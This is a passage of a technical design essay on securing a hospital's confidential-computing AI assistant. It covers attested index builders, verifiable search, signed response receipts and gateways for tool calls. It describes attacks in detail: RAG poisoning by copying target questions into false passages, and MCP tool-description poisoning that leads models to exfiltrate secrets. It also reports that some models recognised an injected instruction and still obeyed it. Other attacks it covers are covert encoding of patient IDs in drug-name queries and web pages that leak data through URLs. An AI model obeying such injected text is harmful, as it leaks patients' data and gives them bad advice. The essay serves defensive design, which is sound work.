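The hospital could instead approve the program that builds the snapshots. This builder would run in a confidential VM, and its measurement would appear in the quote. It would fetch documents from a fixed list of sources, split them into chunks, compute the vectors, build the search graph and sign the result. The hospital would approve the builder, the embedding model and the list of sources once, and would not have to approve each hourly version.

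This also solves the problem of mismatched vectors. Only the builder supplies vectors, and a verifier doesn't need to reproduce them exactly, because the quote shows which program computed them.

The weakness is that anyone who can write to an authorized source can put text in front of patients. If a contractor uploads a false dosing table to the hospital's document system, the builder will index it correctly and sign the snapshot within the hour. A pharmacist who had to approve each snapshot might notice the change. But someone who has to approve 24 versions a day will probably stop reading them, or the hospital will let a script sign them. A script's signature is worth less than an attested builder's because it doesn't show how the snapshot was made.

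A combination would work best. The builder could accept routine documents, such as visiting hours, without further approval, but require two named pharmacists to sign any change to a dosing table. The policy in the quote would contain this rule, so the operator couldn't relax it.

The host may still control the storage the builder reads from, and could withhold some documents or supply others twice. The builder therefore needs a way to confirm that it has read exactly the records the hospital authorized.

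### Hashing 10 million chunks

An incremental multiset hash suits this comparison. A multiset is a collection in which the order doesn't matter but the number of copies does. Its hash is

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

M is the collection, b stands for each distinct record in it, and M_b is the number of copies of b. The function h maps a record to a member of a finite field, here the whole numbers below a large prime q, with arithmetic modulo q. If the collection holds two copies of A and one of B, its hash is h(A)² × h(B) mod q.

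Adding a record C multiplies the hash by h(C). Deleting A multiplies it by the inverse of h(A), the number that cancels h(A) modulo q. Neither operation needs the other records, so the amount of computation depends on the size of the change, not the size of the collection. One use of this property, given in *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (2016), is checking a database against its transaction log.

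Chantasantitam and colleagues use this kind of hash for training data in PAL\*M. The hash includes each record's position, so the host can't swap two records unnoticed.

Deleting a record from a retrieval index can shift the positions of all later records, so permanent document and chunk identifiers would work better than positions. They would also prevent the host from swapping the contents of the adult and child dosing tables.

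Chantasantitam and colleagues measured 2.29 to 2.57 milliseconds per record, almost regardless of what the program did with the record afterwards. At 2.5 milliseconds, the hospital's index would take:

- 10,000,000 × 0.0025 s = 25,000 s, or about seven hours, for a first pass on one worker
- 100,000 × 0.0025 s = 250 s, or about four minutes, to add 100,000 new records

Eight workers could finish the first pass in under an hour, because their partial products can be multiplied together in any order. Replacing a record takes about twice as much work as adding one, because the builder has to remove the old version and add the new one.

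A Merkle tree is much faster to compute. A tree over 10 million chunks has 24 levels above the leaves. Replacing 100,000 scattered chunks changes only about 700,000 of the hashes on those levels, because many of the paths to the root merge. Each hash takes 64 bytes of input, or about 45 MB in total. In the PAL\*M tests, ordinary SHA-256 hashed 5.47 GB in 3.06 seconds, so the update should take a few seconds at most, even with the overhead of many small inputs. If each chunk and its vector together take 6 KB, a first pass over all 60 GB would take about half a minute at that speed, plus the time to read the data from disk.

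The multiset hash is slow because every record requires arithmetic with a 2,048-bit prime, which PAL\*M does in Python. Other multiset hashes need less computation. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026), a design for checking data before a new version goes live, adds 256-bit keyed hashes instead of multiplying large numbers. On its own test system, a faster hash and a simpler data format gave a further 3.86-fold speedup.

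With the multiset hash, the hospital's document system and the builder can each keep a single 256-byte number and compare the two, even if they store the records in different orders. A Merkle tree for the same index needs about 640 MB of hashes, and both sides have to agree on the order of the records first.

But a multiset hash can't prove that one passage belongs to a snapshot. For any passage b, an attacker can divide the published hash by h(b) and present the result as the product of all the other records. Multiplying that result by h(b) gives the published hash whether or not b was in the collection. Checking a multiset hash also requires reading the whole index, while a search reads only a small part of it. It therefore makes sense for the builder to check its sources with a multiset hash and publish a Merkle root for the snapshot.

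Someone may then want proof that both values cover the same records. PAL\*M can produce a signed statement of this, taking 3.65 milliseconds per record, or about ten hours for the whole index on one worker.

### Proving that a search was correct

Suppose the assistant answers a patient's question using three passages. The hospital may want three guarantees, each needing different evidence: that the passages belong to the approved snapshot, that the search should have returned those passages, and that what they say is true and harmless.

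The service can easily prove that a passage belongs to the index by supplying the 24 hashes on the path to the root, which total 768 bytes. *MutMem* (2026), a design for the stored memories of AI agents, also signs a record of each retrieval that covers the order of the results, their content hashes and their versions. Before disclosing an item, it checks whether the item's credentials have been revoked.

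Showing that the returned passages belong to the index doesn't show that the operator searched it honestly. The operator could stop the search early to save computing time, or leave out a passage that embarrasses a sponsor, and return three genuine but less relevant passages.

One remedy is to let the client repeat the search. In the basic version described by Zhou and colleagues, the server sends every vector visited during the search, with Merkle proofs, and the client follows the same path through the graph. For about a million vectors of 3,072 numbers each, the proof for one query was 77.61 MB, 93% of it raw vectors. Their own system, VIDA, replaces the vectors with short cryptographic commitments and one combined proof that the distances are correct. Its fastest version returned and verified 400 results in 519 milliseconds, compared with 6.1 seconds for an earlier method.

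VIDA takes about 5.5 times as long as that method to build its index. Zhou and colleagues describe the build as a one-time step, but a service that rebuilds its index every hour would spend the extra time every hour. VIDA also assumes that the data's owner is honest, so it does not protect against a dishonest hospital employee.

Zero-knowledge proofs show that the search was correct without revealing the index. Avramov and colleagues needed 0.8 seconds to prove a search of a million vectors of 128 numbers each, and 2.0 seconds for 100 million. The proof was 16.5 kB, and a client could check it in less than a tenth of a second. Ordinary text embeddings are longer, and with them the highest-quality setting in a complete question-answering system took 13.3 seconds per question. Compressing the embeddings to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds, but answer scores fell by 3.5 to 6.1 points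 out of 100.

Qiu and colleagues produce a proof only when somebody disputes a result, which is a sensible way to avoid most of the proving work. Proving took 0.79 seconds for an index with room for 8,192 vectors and 24 seconds for one with room for 65,536, and the proof for the larger index needed 447 GiB of memory.

The example service already runs in an attested VM, so the operator can more simply include the search program in the measured platform and produce no proof for each query. Qiu and colleagues object that this moves trust to the chip makers and requires protected hardware for every search, even if nobody audits one. But the hospital already relies on that hardware to protect its patients' questions. Proofs seem more useful when an outside company runs the vector database on ordinary machines. This may be common, since *When Agents Handle Secrets* reports that no deployed confidential-computing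 framework for agents protects long-term vector stores.

### Poisoned documents in an approved index

A search proof takes the index as given, so if an attacker's passage or altered vector is the best match for a question, a correct search will return it and the proof will be valid. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, is therefore too optimistic in expecting verifiable search to have the effect of "eliminating retrieval hijacking risks".

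To work, a poisoned passage must rank near the top of the retrieval results and lead the model to the wrong answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, that did both. The attacker copied the target question to the start of a false passage, which made it rank highly, and wrote the rest to support the wrong answer. With five such passages per question, the attack succeeded in most attempts on several benchmarks. *ToxicRAG* (2026) limits the attacker to one document per question.

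Small collections are especially easy to poison. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), one malicious rule was retrieved for about 85% of prompts. It made up 1.6% of the knowledge base, which implies a total of about 60 rules. In another experiment, poisoning succeeded less often as the collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand.

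The size of the index, even at 10 million chunks, probably gives little protection to patients who take a rare drug. A passage written for one question is ranked mainly against genuine passages on the same subject, and the hospital may have only two or three about that drug.

Automatic screening of new documents doesn't reliably solve this. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried a language model trained to spot contradictions, but it did worse than guessing, classifying a near-copy with one changed fact as agreeing with the original. A near-duplicate detector worked almost perfectly unless the whole passage had been paraphrased. The checks made two errors on 19 test updates, both involving content. The screen quarantined a harmless addition and mishandled a poisoned one.

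*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists other defenses, including filters on retrieved passages and methods that limit a passage's influence on the answer. For example, the assistant could give a dose only if passages from two separately approved documents agree on it. This would keep a single false document from determining the dose, but an attacker who can add several could still do so.

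For dosing tables, the hospital still needs a pharmacist to read the changes. If a false document gets through, the numbered snapshots show how long it was available. For example, if it first appeared in version 4,790 and the hospital removed it after version 4,812, it was available for about 23 hours. To find the patients who received bad advice, the hospital also needs a record of which snapshot and passages each answer used.

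## Tool plugins and external tool servers

The hospital can read the documents in its index before any patient sees them, but a tool's output may not exist until the model calls the tool. That call can also send patient data to another company's computer.

Suppose St Mary's two tools are a dose calculator and a drug-interaction checker. The calculator is a plugin, a program that the loader admits into the confidential VM. The checker runs on a remote server owned by a company that sells drug information.

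### Inside or outside the VM

The plugin adds code to the trusted system. The loader can hash the plugin and its libraries, then approve and log them like any other artifact. But once running, the plugin could tamper with the loader or read another customer's data, so the calculator should run with low privileges and no network connection, and receive only the numbers it needs. Omega's design takes this approach with agents, which can reach the network only through a more privileged layer.

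The remote checker adds no code to the VM, but it runs outside the VM's hardware protection. Although the connection is encrypted, the company's server has to decrypt the request to answer it. The reply then goes into the prompt, where it can change what the model does next and what it tells the patient.

Some tools carry both risks. A calculator might run inside the VM but look up each drug on an outside website. The loader's hash of the calculator would be correct, but patient data would still leave the VM. A plugin's manifest should therefore list every outside address the plugin may contact, and the VM should block all others.

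### One call through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that lets AI applications find and call tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, reports that Anthropic introduced it in late 2024 and that the major model providers have since adopted it. The program that requests a tool is the client, and the program that offers tools is the server. (An MCP server can also run locally, so a plugin inside the VM may use the same format.)

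Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. The table shows the resulting tool call step by step and marks what the service's attestation quote covers, directly or through the loader's signed statements.

| Step | Where | Does the quote cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The client asks for the tool list, and the server returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs | Remote server | No |
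| The client puts the descriptions into the prompt | VM | Yes |
| The model chooses "check_interaction" and fills in the two drug names | VM | It covers the software and the model, but not whether the choice is sensible |
| The client sends the call | VM, then network | Yes, until the data leaves |
| The server looks up the drugs and returns a sentence about bleeding | Remote server | No |
| The client adds the sentence to the prompt, and the model answers | VM | Yes, but not whether the sentence is true |

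An external tool server supplies its tool's description, and the model reads it as part of its instructions. A malicious server can therefore influence the model before anyone calls the tool.

A server can also change its tool list over time and show different lists to callers with different credentials, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026). An auditor who connects with a separate account could therefore see a harmless list while the hospital's service receives another. Servers that offer change notices should send one when the list changes, but a dishonest operator can suppress it. The loader therefore needs to check every list the client fetches, even when no notice has been sent.

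### Changes after approval

If the hospital approves a tool called "check_interaction", it has approved only the name. The company can later replace the program behind that name, rewrite the description, ask for more data or return different answers. Even an unchanged description is only the company's account of what its tool does. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol has no built-in way to check a tool definition against a hash, and that current clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

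Such changes are common, though most are probably innocent. Kraishan examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6% the change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. More worryingly, 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same registry name, which could be the result of a takeover or an ordinary change of hosting company.

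Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reports much slower change. Within 30 days, 3.3% of servers had a new description, and 11.9% had a change in some part of their entry. The two results are compatible because Bharti followed every listed server for a fixed period, while Kraishan counted changes over up to a year among servers that had already published an update.

Both studies looked at the registry's entries, which don't include tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools themselves and found that the latest server versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%.

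An update can also pass every compatibility test and still give a tool more power. Suppose the interaction checker adds an optional input called "patient_history". All the old calls still work, but the model may start filling in the new field. *SchemaCaps* (2026) looked for updates that widened a tool's authority while keeping every old call valid, and found them in 20 of 228 pairs of successive releases, all from six servers. This was a pilot on a small selection of servers, so the rate may not apply to MCP as a whole.

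None of these studies measured how often a change is malicious. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) measured what happens when a change is malicious. In July 2026 they connected 18 models to a legitimate tool server and a malicious one, using 11 agent frameworks (software that links a model to its tools) and one set-up with no framework. The user's request was always harmless, but text from the malicious server contained instructions for the model to do something else, such as sending a planted secret to an outside address.

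Across 45 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the completed tests. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. In 12.1% of the successful attacks, the secret reached the researchers' outside server, completing the theft. In another 23.0%, the model contacted that server without delivering the secret. Most of the others were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the request and forwarded nothing. A real attacker's tool could have forwarded the data, so the proportion of completed thefts might be higher in practice.

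The frameworks provided almost no deliberate protection. None of them inspected tool descriptions or compared a new tool list with the previous one. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups, including the one with no framework. The models' own resistance was also unreliable. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the instruction as an attack and then carried it out.

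Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test Llama 3.1 8B, the base model in the example service. In their tests of two newer Llama models, 28.1% and 44.1% of the attacks succeeded. A customer's adapter could also raise or lower the base model's resistance, so the operator shouldn't count on the model to recognize a poisoned tool.

### Pinned descriptions and attested servers

The operator can pin the tool's description, require the remote server to attest itself, send every call through a measured gateway, or ask the user.

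| Problem | Pinned description | Attested server | Measured gateway | User confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server rewrites the description | Blocks the new text | Detects it only if the measurement covers the text | Limits the calls that result | The user may not notice |
| The code changes behind the same description | Doesn't detect it | Detects a new measurement | Limits the data sent | Doesn't detect it |
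| Private data goes to an approved address | Doesn't stop it | Identifies the program that receives it | Stops what the rules cover | The user can refuse |
| The server returns a false answer | Doesn't detect it | Identifies the program that produced it | Can limit later calls | The user probably can't tell |

To pin a description, the loader hashes the whole tool definition (its name, description, accepted inputs and server address) and accepts only definitions that the hospital has signed. If the company adds "patient_history", the hash changes and the tool stops working until the hospital approves the new version. Bharti's results support this approach over periodic reviews of the servers that change most often. A reviewer who had time to recheck 5% of servers and chose them by their history of changes would catch only about a fifth of the already known servers whose descriptions changed.

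Someone still has to judge the first version. Shaikh and Montaruli tried an automatic scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The scanner is useful as a first filter, but a person should read the description before signing it.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that each server also publish a signed statement of its identity and the most sensitive data it may handle. "Attested" here means signed, with no hardware evidence. The service checks the signature against keys fixed at start-up. Each approved server has a closed list of tools the service may use, so the service could search a Gmail account but not delete messages. Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different disguised tool names, and the software refused all of them before sending anything. Because the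 software accepts only exact matches, this result mostly confirms that the check has no obvious bugs. The design assumes that the people sharing a gateway trust one another, so the example service would need to add its own separation between 1,000 customers.

A hardware-attested server would run in its own confidential VM. The hospital's service would check the server's quote before sending any drug names, just as the hospital checks the service's quote. If the drug company restarted its server with different code, the measurement would change and the service could refuse to connect.

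This would also keep the drug company's cloud provider from reading the requests. But the company's server has the same gap as the hospital's service, because its drug database may change every day after launch. The server would need its own loader and signed snapshots, and its approved rules would have to cover any other companies it contacts. As with any measured program, somebody would also have to inspect the code.

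Adoption is a more immediate obstacle. Metere wrote in June 2026 that public MCP servers didn't publish even the kind of signed statements the proposal calls for. Bodea and colleagues name "tool attestation" as Omega's defense against poisoned tools, but Omega measures components that it fetches and runs itself. They don't explain how it would measure a server on another company's machine. They also left poisoned tools out of their attack tests because they say Omega's design already prevents them.

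### A gateway that checks each call

A gateway is a program inside the VM that every outgoing tool call must pass through. It is part of the measured platform, so the hospital can confirm which gateway is running and then decide what rules to give it. A gateway is the most practical response for existing servers because it doesn't require the tool company's cooperation.

Omega has a small language for such rules. A rule can restrict the destination, the function, the values of its inputs and the number of calls, or require the user's permission. In that language, a rule for the interaction checker might be:

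```
allow_check :- endpointIs("interactions.example")
             ∧ functionIs("check_interaction")
             ∧ isIncluded(argVal("drugs"), drug_names)
             ∧ le(len(argVal("drugs")), 3)
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The call may go only to the named server and function, and "drugs" may contain at most three items, all from the hospital's list of drug names. If a poisoned description leads the model to put the patient's name in the "drugs" field, the gateway rejects the call and returns an error. Omega checks the rules outside the agent's own program, so a hijacked agent can't switch them off.

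Bodea and colleagues tested the rules with an adapted version of MCPSecBench, a collection of attacks on MCP systems. For each of five kinds of attack, they used 20 user prompts, a malicious instruction already in the model's context, and mock tools that reported when the model misused them. They ran the tests ten times with GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Attack | Success without rules | Success with rules |
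|---|---|---|
| Sending private data out | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeating a purchase | 90% | 0% |
| Reading a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Using a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changing the amount of a payment | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

These results show that the gateway enforces its rules. They are weaker evidence that a hospital would choose good rules, because Bodea and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the rules that stopped them. The last result also depends on a person noticing that a $125 payment has become $1,125.

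Blocking a harmful call doesn't make the model choose the correct one. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts without an attack, 71.2% under attack without rules, and 81% under attack with rules. A small DeepSeek model fell from 76% to 18.3% under attack, and the rules raised that only to 27.3%. So the hospital's data might be safe while many patients still got no useful answer. Checking a call took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model to process a request.

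An approved destination can still receive data it shouldn't have. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built signed tools with hidden code that leaked confidential information. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 versions that sent the data to an attacker's host, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. In one case, the tool kept data from earlier calls and added it to a later, legitimate request. Their remedy is to run each call in fresh copies of the tool and give each copy only the data its destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with this method. It works for plugins, which the service can restart, but the hospital can't make a remote company's server delete what it kept from an earlier call.

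Even the strict rule above leaves a narrow channel for leaking data. If the hospital's list has 2,000 drug names, there are about 8 billion ordered lists of three, enough to encode any nine-digit patient number. A hijacked model could use a prearranged code to pass the number to a malicious server in what looked like an ordinary query. This attack seems unlikely, but it shows that limiting the inputs reduces a leak without ruling it out. The hospital could narrow the channel further by having the gateway sort the names and reject any drug that isn't in the patient's question or medication list.

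### Asking the user

The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show the user the inputs before sending them. This works well for decisions about the user's own information. A patient can easily understand a request to send "warfarin, ibuprofen" to a named company, and may have reasons for refusing that no general rule could cover.

Patients are much less able to judge whether a tool is safe. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies in which people widely struggled to identify malicious MCP servers. The approval screen can also mislead them. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes special characters that the screen doesn't display but the model still receives. None of the 209 Unicode-encoded attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study worked, so current models may often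 ignore such text. The gateway should still reject invisible characters, because doing so is easy.

The gateway should also build the confirmation screen from the exact data it is about to send. If the tool or the model wrote the summary, the patient might approve "check two drugs" while the request contained a full medical history. Confirmation works only if it is rare, because a patient who has to approve every harmless lookup will probably stop reading the requests, and nobody is available to approve them during an overnight job.

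### Public web search

Suppose the hospital also wants its assistant to search the public web. The search company is unlikely to run its whole system on hardware that the hospital can verify. Even if it did, the web pages belong to millions of other people and can change between searches. Nobody can approve the results in advance, but the hospital can control what the assistant sends to the search company and record the results.

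A parent writes, "My son Tom Reilly, 8, is being treated for leukemia and has a fever. Can he have ibuprofen?" The model tries to use the whole message as a search query. The hospital's rule allows one search per question, sent to one search company, and limits it to 100 characters. It also blocks any name, address or number found in the patient's record. The gateway rejects the query, so the model tries again with "ibuprofen fever child leukemia treatment". The search company receives the request from the service rather than the parent's phone, which also helps hide who is asking.

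The filter can't remove everything that might identify someone. A search for a very rare disease and a small town could identify the patient even without a name. For questions like that, the hospital could turn search off or require the parent's permission. If the parent refuses, the assistant can still answer from the hospital's own index.

Opening the pages gives data another way to leak. A malicious page could contain instructions for the model to open an address on the attacker's website that ends in "leukemia", and the request would send that word to the attacker. Having the search company return the text of the pages is safer, because the service then contacts only one outside party. Alternatively, the gateway could open only addresses that exactly match those in the search results.

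Text from the web may also contain instructions meant to control the hospital's other tools. The gateway can't reliably detect these instructions, but it can limit their effects. In Omega's language, a rule for the appointment system could include `eq(numCalls("web_search"), 0)`, which would allow a booking only if the model hadn't yet searched the web. The rule would sometimes block a legitimate request, and the parent would have to book the appointment separately.

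For each search, the gateway can record the exact words, the destination, the time, the hash of the rule that allowed it and a copy of the reply. It should record everything except the reply before sending the search, so that a crash can't leave a search unrecorded. The record is complete only if the gateway is the VM's sole route to the network, which the measured configuration has to enforce. As in the shared event log, other customers should see only hashes of these entries.

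The service could then show the parent an accurate notice:

> The assistant sent the search "ibuprofen fever child leukemia treatment" to search.example at 14:02. The company that runs search.example can read these words, and our hardware protection does not apply on its servers. The hospital's rule allows one search of up to 100 characters and blocks names, addresses and numbers from the patient's record.

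Every sentence in this notice describes something the gateway did or the hospital can check. A promise that the search company deletes its records would rest on a contract instead, and the notice should say so. A service that advertises that nobody outside the protected hardware can read a patient's words has to change that claim before turning search on.

The stored reply is as important as the outgoing text. If the assistant gives bad advice and the web page changes the next day, the hospital can still read the text the model received.

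## Tying a response to the artifacts that produced it

The event log can show that the hospital's adapter version 7 and index version 4,812 were both in the VM at 14:02, but not whether the server used them to answer a particular patient, because the VM also holds the artifacts of 999 other customers. Showing this requires a receipt, a signed record that ties one response to its request and to the artifacts used.

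### What a receipt contains

Suppose a patient asks the hospital's assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. The receipt for the answer might contain the following:

| Field | What it records | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Hash of the bytes the service received | Whoever sent them |
| Response | Hash of the bytes the service returned | Whoever received them |
| Challenge | Random number sent with the request | The client that chose it |
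| Base model | Hash of the Llama 3.1 8B weights | Anyone with the approved hash |
| Adapter | Hash of version 7's manifest | The hospital |
| Index | Version 4,812, its root, and hashes of the passages used | The hospital |
| Tool calls | Destination, and hashes of each call and reply | The hospital, from the gateway's record |
| Approval policy | Hash of the rules in force | Anyone with a copy of the rules |
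| Time and serial number | The VM's own clock and counter | Nobody, from the receipt alone |
| Quote | Hash of the quote that vouches for the signing key | Anyone who obtains that quote |

The last column matters because a signature shows only that the software in the VM asserted these values. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a proposed standard (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), makes the same distinction between fields that a client can compare with something it already holds and fields that it has to take on trust.

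AIR has 16 required fields, and a typical receipt is less than 1 KB. It leaves retrieved passages and tool calls to a future version. It has only one field for a model hash, so the example service would have to use that field for the hash of a manifest that lists both the base model and the adapter.

AIR identifies the policy by a label the operator chooses. A hash is safer because the operator can't change the rules and keep the same hash. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains how customers on AMD hardware can compare such a hash with the hash of the published policy file.

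The signed fields also need clear boundaries. EigenCloud's *Verify Signature* describes a service that joins a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output with nothing between them, then signs the result. Someone could move the last words of a patient's question to the start of the answer, and the signature would still be valid. Hashing the request and the response separately prevents this.

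Another difficulty is that programs between the patient and the service can change the request. The hospital's app probably adds standing instructions to each question, so the patient's device never has the exact bytes that the service received. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes that each trusted program on the way sign a short record linking the request it received to the one it passed on. Programs that edit the answer can sign similar records. The patient can then follow the chain of records, though they don't show that the edits were sensible.

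### Checking a receipt against the quote

Phala's *Receipt* documents a working format from a company that sells access to models in confidential VMs. With the hospital's artifacts added, the check would go like this:

1. The client gets and checks a fresh quote, as it does for the loader's key. This quote covers a hash of the service's list of public keys, which the client recomputes.
2. The client sends the patient's question over an encrypted connection whose key is on that list.
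3. When the answer arrives, the client fetches the receipt and checks its signature with the receipt key from the same list.
4. The client hashes the question it sent and the answer it received, and compares both with the receipt.
5. The client confirms that the receipt contains the challenge it sent with the question, and compares the adapter, index and policy hashes with the approved ones.

Phala's receipts support the first four steps but contain none of the items in the fifth. Without step 1, the signature would be worthless, because anyone can generate a key and use it to sign a convincing receipt.

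AIR receipts also include a copy of the platform's measurements. The VM's own software writes this copy, so the client has to compare it with the quote before relying on it. On Intel TDX, AIR makes runtime register 3 optional, but the example service's loader records adapters there, so the hospital's client should reject a receipt that omits that register.

Tsyrulnikov also requires a key that signs only receipts. The loader would therefore need a second key for its statements about newly admitted adapters. Otherwise, someone might be able to pass off one kind of signed message as the other.

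So far, Tsyrulnikov's software performs the full check only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, another form of protected VM. On Intel TDX, its receipts refer to a quote from start-up, and separate evidence supports the signing key. Under AIR, those receipts count only as signed logs, without proof that they came from protected hardware.

### A quote for each response, or for many

The most direct method is to get a new hardware-signed statement for every response. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* does this for a program that runs a safety filter around an AI agent. For a user's message x and response r, the program computes

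d = H(x, r)

The hardware signs d together with the program's measurement, and the user recomputes d to check that the evidence belongs to this exchange. The researchers tested this on Nitro Enclaves. They altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed evidence in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification detected the change every time. Getting the evidence took about a tenth of a second per response.

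The example service could use the hash of the whole receipt as d. A thief would then have no receipt key to steal and use on another computer. On TDX, each quote would also contain the current value of register 3, so the hospital could match the answer to an exact point in the event log.

But a fresh quote doesn't make the software's report more accurate. The program in the VM still sets d, so an attacker who took over the program after launch could get the hardware to sign a false value. In the filter experiments, the agent was loaded after the measurement. The language model ran on another company's servers, so the evidence covered the program that called the model but not the model itself.

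With an attested key, the hardware signs a quote for the key once, and the software then uses the key to sign each receipt. Phala does this, and it takes much less work per response, but the quote may be weeks old. Tsyrulnikov warns that such a receipt doesn't show that the model ran at the time of the quote. Anyone who stole the key could also forge receipts until clients stopped accepting it.

The example service could reduce the first problem by getting a new quote after each change to its artifacts, about 133 times a day. Each receipt would point to the latest quote, whose register 3 would already include the hospital's current adapter.

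In a third method, the loader collects receipts for a minute, builds a Merkle tree over them and signs the root. At the 7.61 requests a second used earlier, each tree covers about 457 receipts. Each client gets nine hashes, or 288 bytes, that connect its receipt to the root. The loader could also put the root in a fresh quote, so that one quote a minute would give every response direct hardware evidence.

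Clients then wait up to a minute for proof, and a crash could leave several hundred answers without proof. This would suit the law firm that has documents summarized overnight, but a hospital patient may act on an answer within seconds, so there the loader could sign each receipt immediately and also include it in the next batch.

If the operator publishes batch roots in a public log, an auditor can also use a root's log date to confirm that the receipts in that batch existed by then. A client's challenge proves that a receipt is fresh only to that client. Without the log, an auditor who reads the receipt a year later has only the VM's clock to go by, and a compromised VM can record a false time. The log would not reveal receipts that the service never submitted, so the auditor should also look for gaps in the serial numbers.

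### Whether any production service signs its outputs

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain of evidence. Separate signed records cover the training data, the finished weights, any quantized copy, and the deployment, and each record contains a hash of the one before it. The signature on an output covers hashes of the request, the response and the deployed weights, and identifies the deployment record. An auditor could in principle follow the chain from an answer given to a patient back to the training data.

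This is an Internet-Draft, a proposal with no official standing that anyone can submit to the IETF. It expired on October 2, 2026, apparently without a replacement. It has no fields for adapters, retrieval indexes or tools, so the hash of the deployed weights would be the same for all 1,000 customers in the example.

Phala signs a receipt for each response. NEAR AI's *Private Chat FAQ*, written for an alpha version, states that a key generated inside the protected environment signs all messages. Venice, which sells access to models from several providers, also offers signed responses from its protected models. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signs each output in a way that binds it to a specific model version and training data. Given these services, the part about signing each output is hard to defend.

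The evidence supports the second half better. Phala's receipts identify the model only by a name, such as "z-ai/glm-5.3", with no hash of the weights. EigenCloud also signs the model's name, and its signature proves only that the operator's key signed the message. None of these receipts or signatures identifies the training data, so Sharif's full statement may still be correct.

Cohere offers something slightly different. According to Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API*, customers who use its Python software receive an attestation certificate with every response. The certificate describes the processor, GPU, software and policy of the environment that served the response. That is evidence about the machine, but it isn't a signature over the answer. (Cohere also displays a green shield in its app, and warns that nothing ties the shield to a customer's actual connection.)

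According to its documentation, the reseller NanoGPT gets many of its protected models through a gateway called RedPill, whose receipts have the same format as Phala's. NanoGPT normally rebuilds replies before passing them on, so their hashes no longer match the receipts. Customers can request the exact bytes for most of these models, but then lose features such as web search. In NanoGPT's tests, RedPill's receipts were gone within a day. Some replies come through other routes and have no signature.

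RedPill also forwards requests to other companies. In November 2026, the evidence for models reached through NEAR AI covered only NEAR AI's gateway, not the machine running the model. For models reached through Tinfoil, RedPill's record held no hardware evidence. A customer could have a genuine receipt from an attested gateway and still know little about the computer that produced the answer.

### How a receipt could name the wrong artifact

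Even honest software can sign an incorrect receipt if it looks up the adapter at the wrong moment or in the wrong place.

Suppose the operator replaces version 7 of an adapter with version 8 halfway through a 600-token answer. The receipt will list version 7 if the loader looks up the adapter at the start of the answer, and version 8 if it looks at the end. Either receipt is wrong, because both versions contributed to the answer. Version 7 also affects the second half, because the server continues from intermediate results computed with version 7.

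The server should select the adapter version when a request begins, use it for the whole request, and keep version 7 in memory until the last request using it has finished. A second copy takes only 84 MB. If the hospital has withdrawn version 7 because it is dangerous, the server should instead stop generating the answer and mark the receipt as incomplete.

Patients usually see an answer appear a few words at a time, so they need to be able to detect a missing part. Guan uses a chain of hashes for this. Without some labels that the full version adds, it is

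c₀ = H(request)

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ || H(i || chunkᵢ))

Each chunk is a piece of the answer, and i is its position. The service signs the last value, so removing, changing or reordering a chunk makes the check fail. It can also sign intermediate values, so that a patient whose connection drops can verify the part that arrived. The example service could include the adapter's hash in each chunk's hash, so that a change of adapter partway through the answer would show up in the chain.

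Phala's model names would not distinguish version 7 from version 8 if the operator called both "st-marys". A version label doesn't solve this, because in AIR the operator writes that too. Only a hash of the manifest identifies the files and settings, and the loader should compute that hash from the copy of the manifest it admitted.

The GPU may process the hospital's question in the same batch as seven other customers' requests. The server keeps a table that matches each request to an adapter's position in GPU memory. If an error in the table assigns the bank's adapter to the hospital's question, a receipt based on the requested adapter will still list the hospital's. Omega's per-result report has this weakness. A better design would have the server report the memory position it actually passed to the GPU, and have the loader convert that position into the adapter's hash.

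This catches errors in the table but not in the GPU code that reads it. To test that code, the operator could send known prompts through mixed batches and compare the answers with stored ones. The operator should avoid prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely, because rounding could then change the answer.

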